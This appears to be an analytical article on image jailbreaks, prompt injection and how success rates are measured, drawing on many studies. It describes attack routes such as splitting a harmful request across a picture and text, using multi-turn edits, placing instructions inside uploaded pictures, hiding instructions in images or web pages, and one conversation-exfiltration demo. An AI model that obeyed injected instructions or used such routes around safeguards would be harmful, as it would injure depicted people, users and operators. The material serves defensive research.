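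Figures from Yang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's service mainly checks pictures, although they conclude that all the services with any filtering, including Qwen, rely mainly on text. Qwen blocked 11 to 12 percent of edits to unsafe pictures and about 2 percent of edits to safe ones, almost regardless of the request. The same model allowed everything when the researchers ran it on their own machines, so the blocking came from the service around it.

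Gemini and GPT both blocked neutral edits more often when the picture was unsafe, so "vision-blind" is also too strong for them. They were much better at recognising sexual pictures than most other kinds. In the sexual category, GPT allowed 60.4 percent of edits to safe pictures but only 14.8 percent of edits to unsafe ones. In the hate category, the rates were similar, at 65.9 percent for safe pictures and 68.1 percent for unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because developers have worked on detecting nudity for many years, while recognising hate depends more on context.

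Some of the edits that the services allowed were probably fine. A newspaper may have good reason to brighten a photograph of a war, and the researchers accept that the right response to a neutral request is debatable. They recorded only whether the service returned a picture, not whether the picture was harmful. Their category of political content comes from a 2022 OpenAI policy and covers politicians and protests in general, so GPT may have been correctly applying a newer rule when it allowed 70.4 percent of edits to "unsafe" political pictures.

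### Different routes to the same picture

Comparing the finished pictures avoids some of these problems. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) started from 781 descriptions of harmful pictures and wrote several versions of each request: one using only text, one editing a single picture, one combining two pictures, and one building up the result over four turns. They tried to make every component look harmless on its own. Three AI models judged the results, and on a sample their average ratings agreed closely with those of human reviewers.

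| Route to the harmful picture | GPT-5 failures | Gemini 2.5 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Editing one picture | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Combining two pictures | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Four turns of editing | 31.3% | 53.9% |

Routes that involved existing pictures had higher failure rates than text alone in five of the six comparisons. The increases were moderate, ranging from 2.6 to 9.9 percentage points, so pictures made an existing problem worse.

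Some open-weight models had the opposite pattern. OmniGen2 failed in 55.8 percent of cases with text alone but in only 26.1 percent when it had to combine two pictures. As in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a weaker model may look safer only because it often doesn't draw what the request describes.

The obvious defence is to check the picture and the request together, as OpenAI does for Images 2.5. OpenAI's summary of the safety layers for Images 2.0 mentions only separate classifiers for prompts and uploaded pictures.

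It is unclear how much the combined check helps, because OpenAI tested only the system as a whole and had changed other parts of it too. OpenAI mentions picture-based requests only in its "other" category, together with religious satire and jailbreak attempts. A more informative test would run the same set of edits with and without the combined check.

A combined check could first reconstruct the edit the user wants from the pictures and text, then decide whether to allow it. *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (2026), which studies attacks that divide a harmful request between pictures and text, uses an AI judge that interprets all the inputs together before rating the result. For the parrot, the reconstructed edit would be "a parrot beside a bowl of chocolates", which even a text classifier could recognise as forbidden if it were given the rule.

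Some edits would get past even a very good check of the photograph and the request together. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that users might bully someone with pictures whose meaning only the victim would understand. Neither the photograph nor the request shows why such a picture is cruel, so OpenAI relies partly on people reporting the abuse.

### Sequences of edits

The reader could also reach the forbidden picture gradually. She starts with a photograph of her kitchen table and adds a bowl of chocolates, then a parrot on a chair. She moves the parrot to the table and finally asks for it to lower its head. None of the requests mentions feeding, and the last one would be harmless if the bowl contained seeds.

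A check that compares each picture with the one before it would find only small changes. Let d measure the difference between two pictures, and suppose no edit changes the picture by more than δ. After n edits, the total change can still be as large as nδ:

d(x₀, xₙ) ≤ d(x₀, x₁) + … + d(xₙ₋₁, xₙ) ≤ nδ

The four-turn route depends on gaps in the image check, since a perfect check would stop the final picture however the user arrived at it. By the final turn, the prompt contains so little information about the picture that the prompt check can do little to cover those gaps. In tests by Lee and colleagues, this route raised GPT-5's failure rate by about five percentage points and Gemini's by about ten, compared with text alone.

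Giving the prompt check the whole conversation would restore much of the missing information. The check would also need the pictures, because the reader might have uploaded a photograph that already showed the chocolates on the table.

Sometimes the forbidden meaning exists only in a group of pictures. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a 1936 Nazi children's book. One picture shows a prosperous couple consulting a thin Jewish lawyer. In a later picture, the couple are poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Either scene could be ordinary, but together they convey the antisemitic claim that he ruined his clients.

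Generators can now keep the same characters from one picture to the next, which makes it easier to produce hateful stories told over several pictures. Leng and colleagues adapted 55 such stories from posts on 4chan's politics board into sequences of two to five pictures. They requested the stories in English and Chinese and in three visual styles, making 4,950 attempts with five models from Google and OpenAI. The models completed 4,717 of the sequences, and human reviewers judged whether each one conveyed the hateful story. More than 80 percent of each model's completed sequences did, with GPT-Image-2 the highest at 99.0 percent.

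These figures exclude sequences that a model did not complete, so they slightly overstate how often attempts succeeded. Many of the stories might not violate a policy that covers only individual pictures. An operator that wants to stop these stories has to write a rule for groups of pictures and build a check that applies it.

Existing checks did badly on this task. The best model built to detect unsafe content found 34.9 percent of the hateful sets, and a general model that can interpret pictures found 67.5 percent. The researchers raised the detection rate to 80.2 percent by joining the pictures in each set into one image and having a model describe it before judging it.

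They had more success with a monitor that, at every turn, read all the prompts so far and could end the session before the story was complete. It caught 97.3 percent of the hateful stories and wrongly stopped 1.82 percent of the harmless ones. When the user supplied the first picture, a version that also checked that picture caught 92.6 percent and had no false positives.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1.82 percent could be a serious problem on a large service. Suppose one story in a thousand is hateful. Out of a million stories, the monitor would stop about 973 of the 1,000 hateful ones, along with about 18,000 harmless ones. The rate for ordinary comics may be lower, because the researchers designed their harmless stories to resemble the hateful ones. An operator would need to measure the rate on real traffic before letting the monitor end sessions automatically.

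### Marks and writing in an uploaded picture

Many editing tools let users draw on a photograph. Circling a bowl or writing a note beside it can be easier than describing the bowl in the prompt. The text prompt may then be as short as "change this", which gives the prompt check very little to inspect.

Hou and colleagues found that harmful instructions placed inside uploaded pictures got past the safeguards of Nano Banana Pro, a Google image generator, in 80.9 percent of attempts. (If someone other than the user put the instructions there, the case may be prompt injection.)

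The proposed defence uses the vision-language model that some editing models already contain. Before editing starts, that model predicts whether the edited picture would be safe. This step is meant to turn the visual instruction back into language, where these models have had more safety training. The method needs no extra training and adds little delay, because it reuses the work the model has already done to process the picture.

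This defence reduced the success rate of attacks on an open-weight version of Qwen's editing model from 100 to 66.9 percent. In a smaller test that mixed harmful and harmless requests, it recognised 75 percent of the harmful ones, compared with about half when the model had to answer without reasoning first. The first test used all 1,054 pictures in the benchmark and is probably the better guide, so an operator should expect the defence to stop about a third of such attempts. Hou and colleagues say it is weakest against false or misleading content, which the model may need current knowledge to recognise.

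A simpler defence is to extract any writing from the upload and send it to the prompt check. This would catch a note that openly asks for something forbidden, but it would miss circles and arrows, as well as the meaning of a note such as "more of these", which depends on what the note is next to. The combined check that OpenAI uses for Images 2.5 has access to both the note and the picture around it, though OpenAI has not published a test of it on marked pictures.

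### Writing in the finished picture

A generated picture can contain words that nobody typed. If a user asks for "a cheerful poster of treats for parrots", the generator has to choose which treats to list, and it might include chocolate, which is poisonous to parrots. The prompt check can't catch this because it runs before the list exists, and an image check trained to recognise objects may miss it too.

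Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, tried to make seven image generators produce pictures containing harmful writing and succeeded in an average of 65.57 percent of attempts. They call for defences that take writing in pictures into account.

One such defence is to extract the text from the finished picture and run it through a text classifier. Developers have years of experience with these classifiers, and a harmful paragraph is just as recognisable when it comes from a picture of a whiteboard. But the classifier would need to assess the whole poster, because "Never give your parrot chocolate" contains nearly the same words as the dangerous advice, and blocking it would keep a useful warning from readers. The rest of the picture can matter too, as with the "closed" sign at the polling station.

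OpenAI's multimodal monitor should be able to consider the words and the scene together. OpenAI's 2025 tests of GPT-4o's image generator provide some evidence about pictures that contain instructions. The tests included 309 automatically generated conversations about instructions for illicit activities. The system avoided violating output in 97.2 percent of them with the prompt and image checks alone, and in 97.7 percent when the chat model could also refuse, a difference of one or two conversations. But over-refusal doubled, from 2.6 to 5.2 percent.

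Those results look much better than what Ying and colleagues found, but the two tests measured different things. OpenAI's conversations covered the various parts of its policy, whereas Ying and colleagues were trying to defeat the checks. OpenAI's figures also include instructions drawn as diagrams, so they don't show how well the system handles writing in particular.

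## Image jailbreaks compared with text jailbreaks and prompt injection

A chatbot that can draw dangerous instructions on a whiteboard can usually also write them as text. Getting it to write them is a text jailbreak, in which someone chooses an input that makes a language model write what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. The best-known explanation of text jailbreaks dates from 2023, when OpenAI's image generator was still a diffusion model separate from its language models, so the explanation needs testing before anyone applies it to pictures.

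### Two causes of text jailbreaks

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an answer to a forbidden request by submitting a modified version of it. This definition includes failed attempts, whereas an attempt counts as an image jailbreak only if the generator produces the forbidden picture.

They call one cause competing objectives. A developer trains a language model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, and these aims can conflict. Wei and colleagues point to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which GPT-4 is based. Slightly simplified, its training was meant to

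maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · E[log π(z)]

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r scores how much people would prefer that answer. KL measures how far the model π has moved from π₀, its state before this stage of training, and z is ordinary text like the text it was first trained on. The weights β and γ set the balance between the three terms. The first term can reward an appropriate refusal, but the other two reward the model for continuing text much as it did before it learned to refuse. A prompt can exploit this conflict by making a refusal an unlikely continuation, or by including a harmless-looking instruction that a refusal would break.

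The researchers tested this on GPT-4 by adding such demands to 32 forbidden requests. One set of demands got forbidden answers to eight requests and another to seven. When the researchers changed the demands so that they no longer conflicted with refusing, the numbers fell to zero and two, respectively. The original demands had less effect on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, where the first set worked on five requests and the second on none.

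The other cause is mismatched generalisation, which means that a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. The model learns from an enormous range of text but is trained to refuse on a much narrower range, so it may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. GPT-4's greater ability made it vulnerable to requests written in one computer encoding. It understood them and gave forbidden answers to about a third, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, mostly failed to understand them.

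Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data won't solve either problem. They argue for "safety-capability parity": safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a less capable filter cannot flag a request that only the model can read.

Training against a known attack helped only a little. Claude v1.3 appeared to have been trained against harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. But it also refused a harmless request in the same format, and at least one other method worked for each of the 32 forbidden requests.

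The researchers could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained these models, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the explanation a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for such failures were not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks combining several techniques gave further support for mismatched generalisation.

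### A diffusion model behind separate checks

Suppose the bird magazine's generator is a diffusion model with a prompt check before it and an image check after it. The diffusion model is trained only to estimate noise. It turns every embedding into some picture and has no way to refuse. Competing objectives therefore cannot explain why it draws a forbidden cat, because there is no refusal training for a user to set against its other training objectives.

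Language models elsewhere in the product can still have competing objectives. The model that rewrote prompts for DALL-E 3 had learned both to follow instructions and to apply a policy, and a prompt could make the two conflict. The same may be true of a language model that checks prompts.

Concept removal also sets two goals for the diffusion model itself, such as no longer drawing cats while still drawing lynxes well. This differs from the conflict in a chatbot because the diffusion model doesn't weigh a user's demands against a rule. The trade-off in setting a prompt check's threshold also differs from that conflict, because a user's wording can't change the threshold.

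Mismatched generalisation applies much better to image generators. When the generator learns to draw from Finnish prompts but the prompt check doesn't learn Finnish, more forbidden requests get through. Wei and colleagues describe the same cause, except that here the broad ability and the narrower safeguard belong to separate programs.

Because the prompt check and the image generator are separate programs, the magazine can replace the check without retraining the generator. Changing what a chatbot itself refuses usually means training it again. This difference isn't absolute, because companies also put separate filters around their chatbots.

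When the generator put a cat in a living room that was supposed to have none, it misread the request, which neither cause explains. Wei and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks, which draw out an ability the model has, from adversarial examples, which cause a model to make a mistake. A faint pattern that makes an image check classify a cat as a cushion is an adversarial example against the check. If someone uses it to obtain a forbidden picture, it is also an image jailbreak. Image jailbreaks therefore include attacks that the 2023 explanation was not meant to cover.

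### A model that can either refuse or draw

In some multimodal models, a refusal and a picture are alternative continuations of the same sequence of tokens. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes a safety experiment on one of them, the open-weight model Janus-Pro. Using pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for a forbidden subject, the researchers trained the model to refuse requests for them in words and to respond to other requests by starting a picture. It always did one or the other in their tests, so for any prompt

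P(refuse | prompt) + P(draw | prompt) = 1

Competing objectives apply directly to a model like this. Training it to follow instructions makes it more likely to start a picture, and safety training makes it more likely to refuse. A prompt that strengthens the tendency to follow instructions makes refusal less likely. Mismatched generalisation applies too, since the model may be able to draw pictures from kinds of prompt that its refusal training didn't cover.

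Not every model that handles both text and pictures works this way. *Modal Aphasia* notes that another model, Harmon, must by design produce a picture every time, so it resembles the diffusion model in this respect.

A chatbot can stop partway through a forbidden answer and decline, but an image generator that fills a fixed grid of picture tokens, as the first DALL-E did, can't switch to words halfway through. Blocking forbidden pictures therefore depends more on refusing the request before generation starts and on checking the finished image.

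Whether a multimodal model's jailbreaks are really text jailbreaks depends partly on how well refusals learned from text carry over to pictures. Some evidence comes from vision-language models, which read pictures but answer in text. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found, without using pictures, a pattern of activations associated with refusing harmful text, then strengthened it while the models processed pictures. The models refused more unsafe inputs, but also more safe ones.

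Refusals still seem to depend more on words than on pictures. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), researchers paired a neutral question with either a harmful photograph or a picture of harmful writing. Depending on the model, the models refused in 10 to 93 percent of cases with photographs and 61 to 100 percent with writing. They apparently read the writing and treated it much like a typed request. These models don't generate images, so the results are only indirect evidence about image generators.

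Lee and colleagues tested 12 models on both text-to-image and text-to-text requests, and 11 of them failed more often when the output was a picture. GPT-5 failed on 26.4 percent of the text-to-image requests and 6.2 percent of the text-to-text ones. This gap would be expected if refusals carried over only partly from text to pictures. But the two sets of requests used different harmful scenarios and different lists of categories, so the picture requests may have been harder to recognise as harmful.

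Building one model to both interpret and generate pictures may also weaken its refusals in text. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) found that such models were often less safe than the models they were based on, even on text-only tasks. Malicious image editing had the worst safety results of the seven tasks tested. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) found that both gpt-image-2 and an open-weight language model could fail to refuse a harmful message even though its meaning had not changed.

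Commercial products such as ChatGPT complicate the comparison, because a user who persuades the model to draw a forbidden picture still has to get past the image check. The model's training can fail, as in a chatbot, and so can the product's checks, as in the magazine's diffusion system.

### Where prompt injection came from

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3 could follow instructions in the text it was processing instead of its user's instructions. He asked it to translate text that contained an order to ignore the translation task, and GPT-3 followed that order. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison proposed calling this "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Willison later acknowledged on his blog that a Twitter user had used the term four months before him.

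The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an attack on websites that build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types. A visitor can then type something that the database runs as a command. Programmers prevent this by passing the command and the visitor's text separately. Willison hoped for a similar solution for language models, but by April 2023 he considered it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models' design at the time. A language model receives its developer's instructions and everyone else's text as one sequence of tokens. Willison (2025) says the root problem is that the model can't take account of where each token came from.

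*Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024) defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines a developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text.

In Willison's original translation example, the application's own user supplies the untrusted text. Researchers later described an indirect form, in which the text comes from an outside source such as a web page or email. Reserving "prompt injection" for this indirect form makes the comparison with jailbreaks clearer, because a user who overrides a developer's instructions is already doing much the same as a jailbreaker. Under this definition, a jailbreak is a user abusing the operator's trust, and a prompt injection is a third party abusing the trust that the user or the operator places in the system to follow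 only legitimate instructions.

Other sources distinguish the two terms differently. *Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2024), a blog post, treats prompt injection as a method and jailbreaking as one goal an attacker might use it for. According to Physea Labs' *What is an LLM jailbreak* (2026), the security organisation OWASP classes a jailbreak as a form of prompt injection. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes how its author changed his definitions after a discussion on X that included Goodside and Willison.

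A more serious objection is that the two attacks may exploit the same weakness. Willison reports on research into "role confusion", in which a language model misidentifies who is speaking, partly because of the style of the text. Rewriting the hostile text in a different style cut the average success rate of attacks from 61 to 10 percent. If both attacks exploit this weakness, identifying the speaker more accurately should help against both. But it wouldn't settle whether the model should grant a request that really does come from the user, and many jailbreaks turn on that decision.

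Willison accepts that jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, and gives ChatGPT's integration with DALL-E 3 as an example. The integration relied partly on written instructions about which pictures to allow. A user who overrode those instructions to get a forbidden picture would have carried out both an image jailbreak and a prompt injection in Willison's sense.

Willison considers prompt injection far more serious than jailbreaking because it can let an attacker expose private data or misuse an application's tools. He sees embarrassing screenshots as the most common risk from jailbreaks. This ranking fits the chatbots he was discussing better than it fits image generators, because an intimate picture of a real person does harm as soon as it exists.

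### A note on the user's own photograph

A reader of the bird magazine writes "fill this with chocolates" beside the bowl in her own photograph of a parrot, then uploads it. She puts the request in the picture because she expects the prompt check to miss it. If the generator produces the forbidden picture, this is an image jailbreak. It isn't a prompt injection, because she wrote the instruction herself and it should be treated as hers.

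Hou and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on image editors. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) uses a similar setting to test models that answer in text. It keeps the typed prompt the same and varies whether the instruction in the picture is harmful or harmless, so it can measure both over-refusal and failures to refuse.

Knowing that the note came from the reader wouldn't help the magazine, which would still have to judge the note and the photograph together.

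### An instruction in a stranger's picture

Another reader downloads a photograph of an aviary from a forum and asks the generator to brighten it. A seed company has hidden an instruction in the photograph, so the finished picture includes a sack with the company's logo. This is a prompt injection. The reader didn't ask for the advertisement, and the magazine's rules against cats and poisonous food don't cover seed.

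If the magazine forbids pictures of cats, a hidden instruction to add one would be both a prompt injection and an image jailbreak, with the stranger as the attacker. The magazine would be wrong to suspend the reader, who did nothing to defeat its checks.

*Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (2026) demonstrates an attack on image editors that is very close to prompt injection. A malicious service gave users pictures containing an almost invisible logo. When the users took the pictures to another service for editing, the editing model treated the logo as something they wanted and made it part of the result. A strict definition of prompt injection might exclude this attack because the hidden material was a mark, not a written instruction, but both attacks rely on the model treating an attacker's material as part of what the user wants.

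Years earlier, hidden writing had worked against models that answer in text. In October 2023, Willison collected demonstrations on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read pictures. A square that looked blank made the model mention a sale at a shop. Another picture made it send an encoded summary of the conversation to an outside server.

The magazine could tell its generator to ignore all writing in uploads, but that would stop readers from marking up their own photographs. It could instead show the reader any instruction it finds and ask whether to follow it. That would protect the reader with the aviary but wouldn't stop the reader with the parrot, who would say yes. The same file can be a jailbreak when one person uploads it and an injection when another does, so checking the pixels alone can't distinguish the two.

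### A generator that searches the web

A reader asks for a poster with the dates of this year's bird fairs. The generator searches the web before drawing, as ChatGPT Images 2.0 can in thinking mode. One page it finds contains an instruction to leave out a rival fair, and the generator follows it. This would again be a prompt injection, but this reader had even less chance to notice it because she never chose the page.

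If she had written the page herself and sent the generator there to get a forbidden picture, she would be the attacker, and the result would be a jailbreak even though the attack went through a web page.

Prompt injection by an outsider has not yet been shown against image generators, but it seems possible. Images 2.0 can use live search results, and testers showed in December 2024 that hidden text on web pages could change the answers from ChatGPT's search tool. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.0 mentions no test of prompt injection. The company may have run tests it didn't report, and an attack might fail because the product may filter what it retrieves before drawing.

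The closest research concerns systems that retrieve pictures to answer questions. *Vis-Poison* (2026) studies doctored pictures that support a false answer chosen by the attacker. These pictures contain false evidence rather than instructions, and an image generator that uses retrieved pictures could have the same problem. If a retrieved chart wrongly listed chocolate as safe for parrots, the generator could repeat the mistake on a poster while following the user's instructions exactly.

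Limiting the damage is more realistic than recognising every hostile page. The magazine could have one model extract only the dates and places, so that the generator never receives the rest of the page. The image check would still examine the poster but would probably pass one that merely left out a fair, so the reader would need links to the sources to find the mistake. Willison's general advice is to assume that an attacker can make the model do anything it is able to do. A system that can only draw might produce a bad poster, but one that can also read private messages and contact websites might leak those messages.

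### The three side by side

The table describes typical cases. Prompt injection here means the indirect form, with the hostile text coming from a third party.

| | Text jailbreak | Image jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Usually the user | Usually the user | Author of a web page, picture, email or other material |
| Victim | The operator, and anyone harmed by use of the answer | The operator, people in the picture, and viewers it upsets or deceives | Usually the user, sometimes the operator or others |
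| Input | Typed text, sometimes with pictures | A prompt, uploaded pictures, earlier turns | Outside material that the user or the system brings in |
| Place of refusal | The language model and any filters around it | The prompt check, the image check, and the model if it can refuse | Wherever the system separates instructions from other material, if it does |
| Form of output | Text | A picture | Text, a picture, or an action such as a search or a message |
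| Feedback to the attacker | An answer or a refusal, usually within seconds | A picture or a refusal, often without a reason | Often none, unless the result is public or the system sends something back |
| Ease of judging success | Easy to see that the model answered, harder to tell whether the answer is correct | Fairly easy for nudity, hard for deception or hateful meaning | Easy if the attacker wanted a specific action, harder for a subtle change |

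Limits on attempts are useful against jailbreaking because the attacker can revise a prompt after each refusal. In a prompt injection, the author of a hostile web page may never learn what happened, but can test the page in advance on their own account and then wait for many people to find it. Limiting each of those people to a few pictures would do little to stop the attack.

### Is an image jailbreak a text jailbreak with another output?

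Someone who thinks that the difference between the two kinds of jailbreak is superficial could argue as follows:

1. In both, a user chooses an input to get something the operator forbids.
2. In both, a model that has learned to process language interprets the input.
3. Both succeed for the same reasons.
4. The form of the output doesn't affect whether the user has defeated a restriction.
5. Attacks that differ only in the form of their output are of the same kind.

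It would follow that an image jailbreak is a text jailbreak that happens to produce a picture.

The claim about the user's aim holds in typical cases. Even if a diffusion model has not learned to refuse anything, the product built around it does refuse, so the user still has a refusal to overcome. Chatbots also rely partly on filters outside the model, so image generators are not unusual in this respect.

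The claim about language has become weaker for both image and text jailbreaks. The request may be in an uploaded photograph, and a faint pattern that fools an image check isn't language. People can also use pictures to jailbreak a chatbot that answers in text, so these examples don't separate the two kinds very well. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies the two causes identified by Wei and colleagues to such chatbots.

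The argument is weaker on causes. For a diffusion model behind filters, competing objectives explain little unless a language model handles the prompt, and some failures occur because the generator misinterprets a request that the filter interpreted correctly. For a model like Janus-Pro, which either refuses a request or generates an image, both causes apply almost unchanged. Whether the claim is true therefore depends on the system. OpenAI has not said how its current generators are built, so outsiders can't tell from the design whether the claim holds for them.

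Image and text jailbreaks both defeat a restriction, but the restriction can differ with the form of the output. A picture of a paragraph of dangerous instructions contains the same forbidden information as the paragraph itself. A realistic nude picture of a classmate has no such text equivalent. A written description of her might also be abusive, but it wouldn't be a photographic likeness, and a model could be right to treat the two requests differently. It is therefore hard to match this kind of image jailbreak to a particular text jailbreak.

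The last step assumes that the output is the only remaining difference. Someone classifying attacks for a security team might accept that, because the attacker and the aim are the same, but an engineer who has to stop the attacks would have good reason to disagree. A text filter can read the paragraph as the model writes it and stop it, while stopping the nude picture requires an image check and perhaps some way to establish whether the person is real and has consented.

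The argument is thus strongest when a single model decides whether to answer or draw and the forbidden content is information that words can convey. Researchers could test it in that case by switching off the outer checks and asking the model for the same forbidden information as a paragraph and as a picture of that paragraph. Equal refusal rates would suggest that the model's refusals don't depend on the form of the output. If the model refused the paragraph more often, researchers would also need to confirm that it could draw the text legibly, because a garbled picture would not contain the forbidden information.

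## How success is measured and how often jailbreaks succeed

Comparing how often jailbreaks produce a forbidden paragraph with how often they produce a picture of that paragraph would depend on how researchers count successes, and their methods have varied widely. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts they class as successful. Published rates for OpenAI's image generators range from 0 percent to the 86 percent that Choi and colleagues found for disguised requests about public figures. The studies behind these rates tested different systems and subjects, defined an attempt differently, and used different judges to decide whether it succeeded.

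### What the percentage is a percentage of

Suppose a tester sends the bird magazine's generator 100 prompts meant to produce a cat. The prompt check blocks 60 of them. The generator draws three pictures from each of the other 40, for a total of 120. Six of these pictures show a cat, and they come from four prompts. The tester could report any of the following rates.

| What the tester counts | Result | Rate |
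|---|---|---|
| Prompts that got past the prompt check | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Accepted prompts that produced at least one cat | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Pictures that show a cat | 6 of 120 | 5% |
| Prompts of any kind that produced at least one cat | 4 of 100 | 4% |

All four rates are correct. The first, often called a bypass rate, measures only how often prompts pass the prompt check. The last is closest to the share of attempts that succeeded, because it counts blocked prompts as attempts and counts only forbidden pictures as successes.

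Counting a prompt as a success when any one of its pictures succeeds raises the success rate, just as repeated attempts do. If each of three pictures has an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3 percent. The tester's rate rose only from 5 to 10 percent because some of the cats came from the same prompt.

More generally, suppose a tester sends N prompts and draws k pictures from each. If the judge J gives picture j from prompt i a score between 0 and 1, then

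ASR = (1/N) ∑ᵢ 1[maxⱼ J(xᵢⱼ) ≥ t]

The bracket equals 1 if the prompt's highest-scoring picture reaches the threshold t, and 0 otherwise. A larger k can only raise the expected rate, and a higher t can only lower it. Two teams that choose different values of k or t can therefore get different rates from the same generator and prompts.

### Judges and their errors

A judge can miss violating pictures, which lowers its recall, or flag harmless ones, which lowers its precision (the share of flagged pictures that are violations). Precision also depends on how common violations are. Suppose the magazine's judge finds 90 percent of cats and wrongly flags 2 percent of other pictures. If 300 of 1,000 pictures show cats, it flags 270 of them and 14 others, so its precision is 95 percent. If only ten show cats, it flags nine of them and about 20 others, so its precision falls to 31 percent and the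 tester would report 29 cats instead of ten. A judge that worked well on a poorly protected generator can therefore greatly exaggerate the success rate on a well-protected one.

*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI security company White Circle, compared automatic judges with people. Human annotators labelled about 1,300 generated pictures as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and only explicit violations counted as successes.

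The table shows how well three judges detected nudity in pictures from four commercial systems. NudeNet is an open-source nudity detector, and InternVL2 is an open-weight model that interprets pictures. The third judge is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and White Circle gave it strict written criteria. Each cell shows precision, then recall.

| System | NudeNet | InternVL2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
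| Nano Banana Pro | 0.60 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.88 | 0.51 / 0.73 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.67 / 0.08 | 0.35 / 0.79 | 0.67 / 0.70 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.33 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.29 / 0.95 | 0.56 / 0.91 |

NudeNet found about 13 of the 122 violating pictures from these systems (recall of 0.05 to 0.24). InternVL2 found most of the 122, but at least 65 percent of the pictures it flagged were not explicit violations.

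NudeNet did much better on Leonardo.ai, another commercial generator, where its recall was 0.55. A likely reason is that Leonardo.ai let more blatant nudity through. On a system with a good image check, the pictures that reach the user are mostly ones an ordinary detector would also miss.

The Gemini judge was better balanced, but between a third and a half of the pictures it flagged for nudity were false alarms. White Circle therefore used it to select likely violations and relied on people for its main results. The company had chosen many of the pictures for labelling because they had high Gemini scores, so the precision and recall could differ on an ordinary mix of pictures.

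When asked to judge a set of 582 pictures, GPT-4.1 refused on 242, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error on 261. A tester who treated those refusals as "no violation found" would make the generator look much safer than it was.

People disagreed too. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For nudity, kappa ranged from 0.46 to 0.57, depending on the system. For pictures from DALL-E 3, it was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. The success rate for hateful pictures therefore depends heavily on who labels them.

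The annotators belonged to the team that wrote the paper and had no detailed instructions or examples. A clearer rule might have improved their agreement, especially on hate. Outside annotators would also have been better, since White Circle was testing its own method. Excluding borderline pictures reduces the risk that the company inflated its results, but outsiders might set a different threshold.

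### Rescoring earlier results

Automated testing makes a bad judge more damaging. A program that keeps changing its prompts to get a higher score may learn to produce pictures that the judge wrongly counts as successes. White Circle ran one older method whose own judge counted every attempt as a success, while the calibrated Gemini judge counted none.

RPG-RT is a more prominent example. Its developers had reported a 31.33 percent success rate on DALL-E 3. When Kharlapenko and colleagues ran it with NudeNet as the judge, it succeeded on 17 of 33 prompts. The Gemini judge found three violating pictures in 990 calls to the generator, or 0.3 percent.

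Some of that fall occurs because NudeNet's 17 successes are a share of prompts, while Gemini's three are a share of calls. Gemini's three pictures came from one to three of the 33 prompts, so the comparable rate is 3 to 9 percent. That is still far below NudeNet's 52 percent, so most of the apparent success was due to the judge.

The original 31.33 percent is harder to assess. RPG-RT's developers used ten hand-picked prompts that they did not publish, so White Circle had to use others. OpenAI may also have changed DALL-E 3's checks in the meantime. The new test shows the published rate was a poor guide to how the method later performed on different prompts, but it doesn't prove the original count was wrong.

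### White Circle's rates by system

White Circle then tested its own automated method, which first adapted to each system and then reused what had worked best. It made three attempts at a picture with each prompt and counted one explicit nude as a success. Tests on GPT-Image-2, the version of ChatGPT Images 2.0 for developers, used its stricter default moderation setting.

| System | First stage, confirmed by people | Second stage, flagged by Gemini | Second stage, confirmed by people |
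|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.ai | 40.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| DALL-E 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 5.7% | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 1.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |

The differences between the last two columns show why human review mattered. On DALL-E 3, people confirmed only a little over half of the prompts that Gemini had counted as successes. The confirmed rates may be slightly low, because reviewers looked only at the pictures Gemini flagged and could not find any it missed.

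Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos* (2026) attributed the 13 percent to ChatGPT in its headline. The figure is for DALL-E 3, which OpenAI had already withdrawn from developers when the article appeared in October. The rate for the much newer GPT-Image-2 was about a quarter as high.

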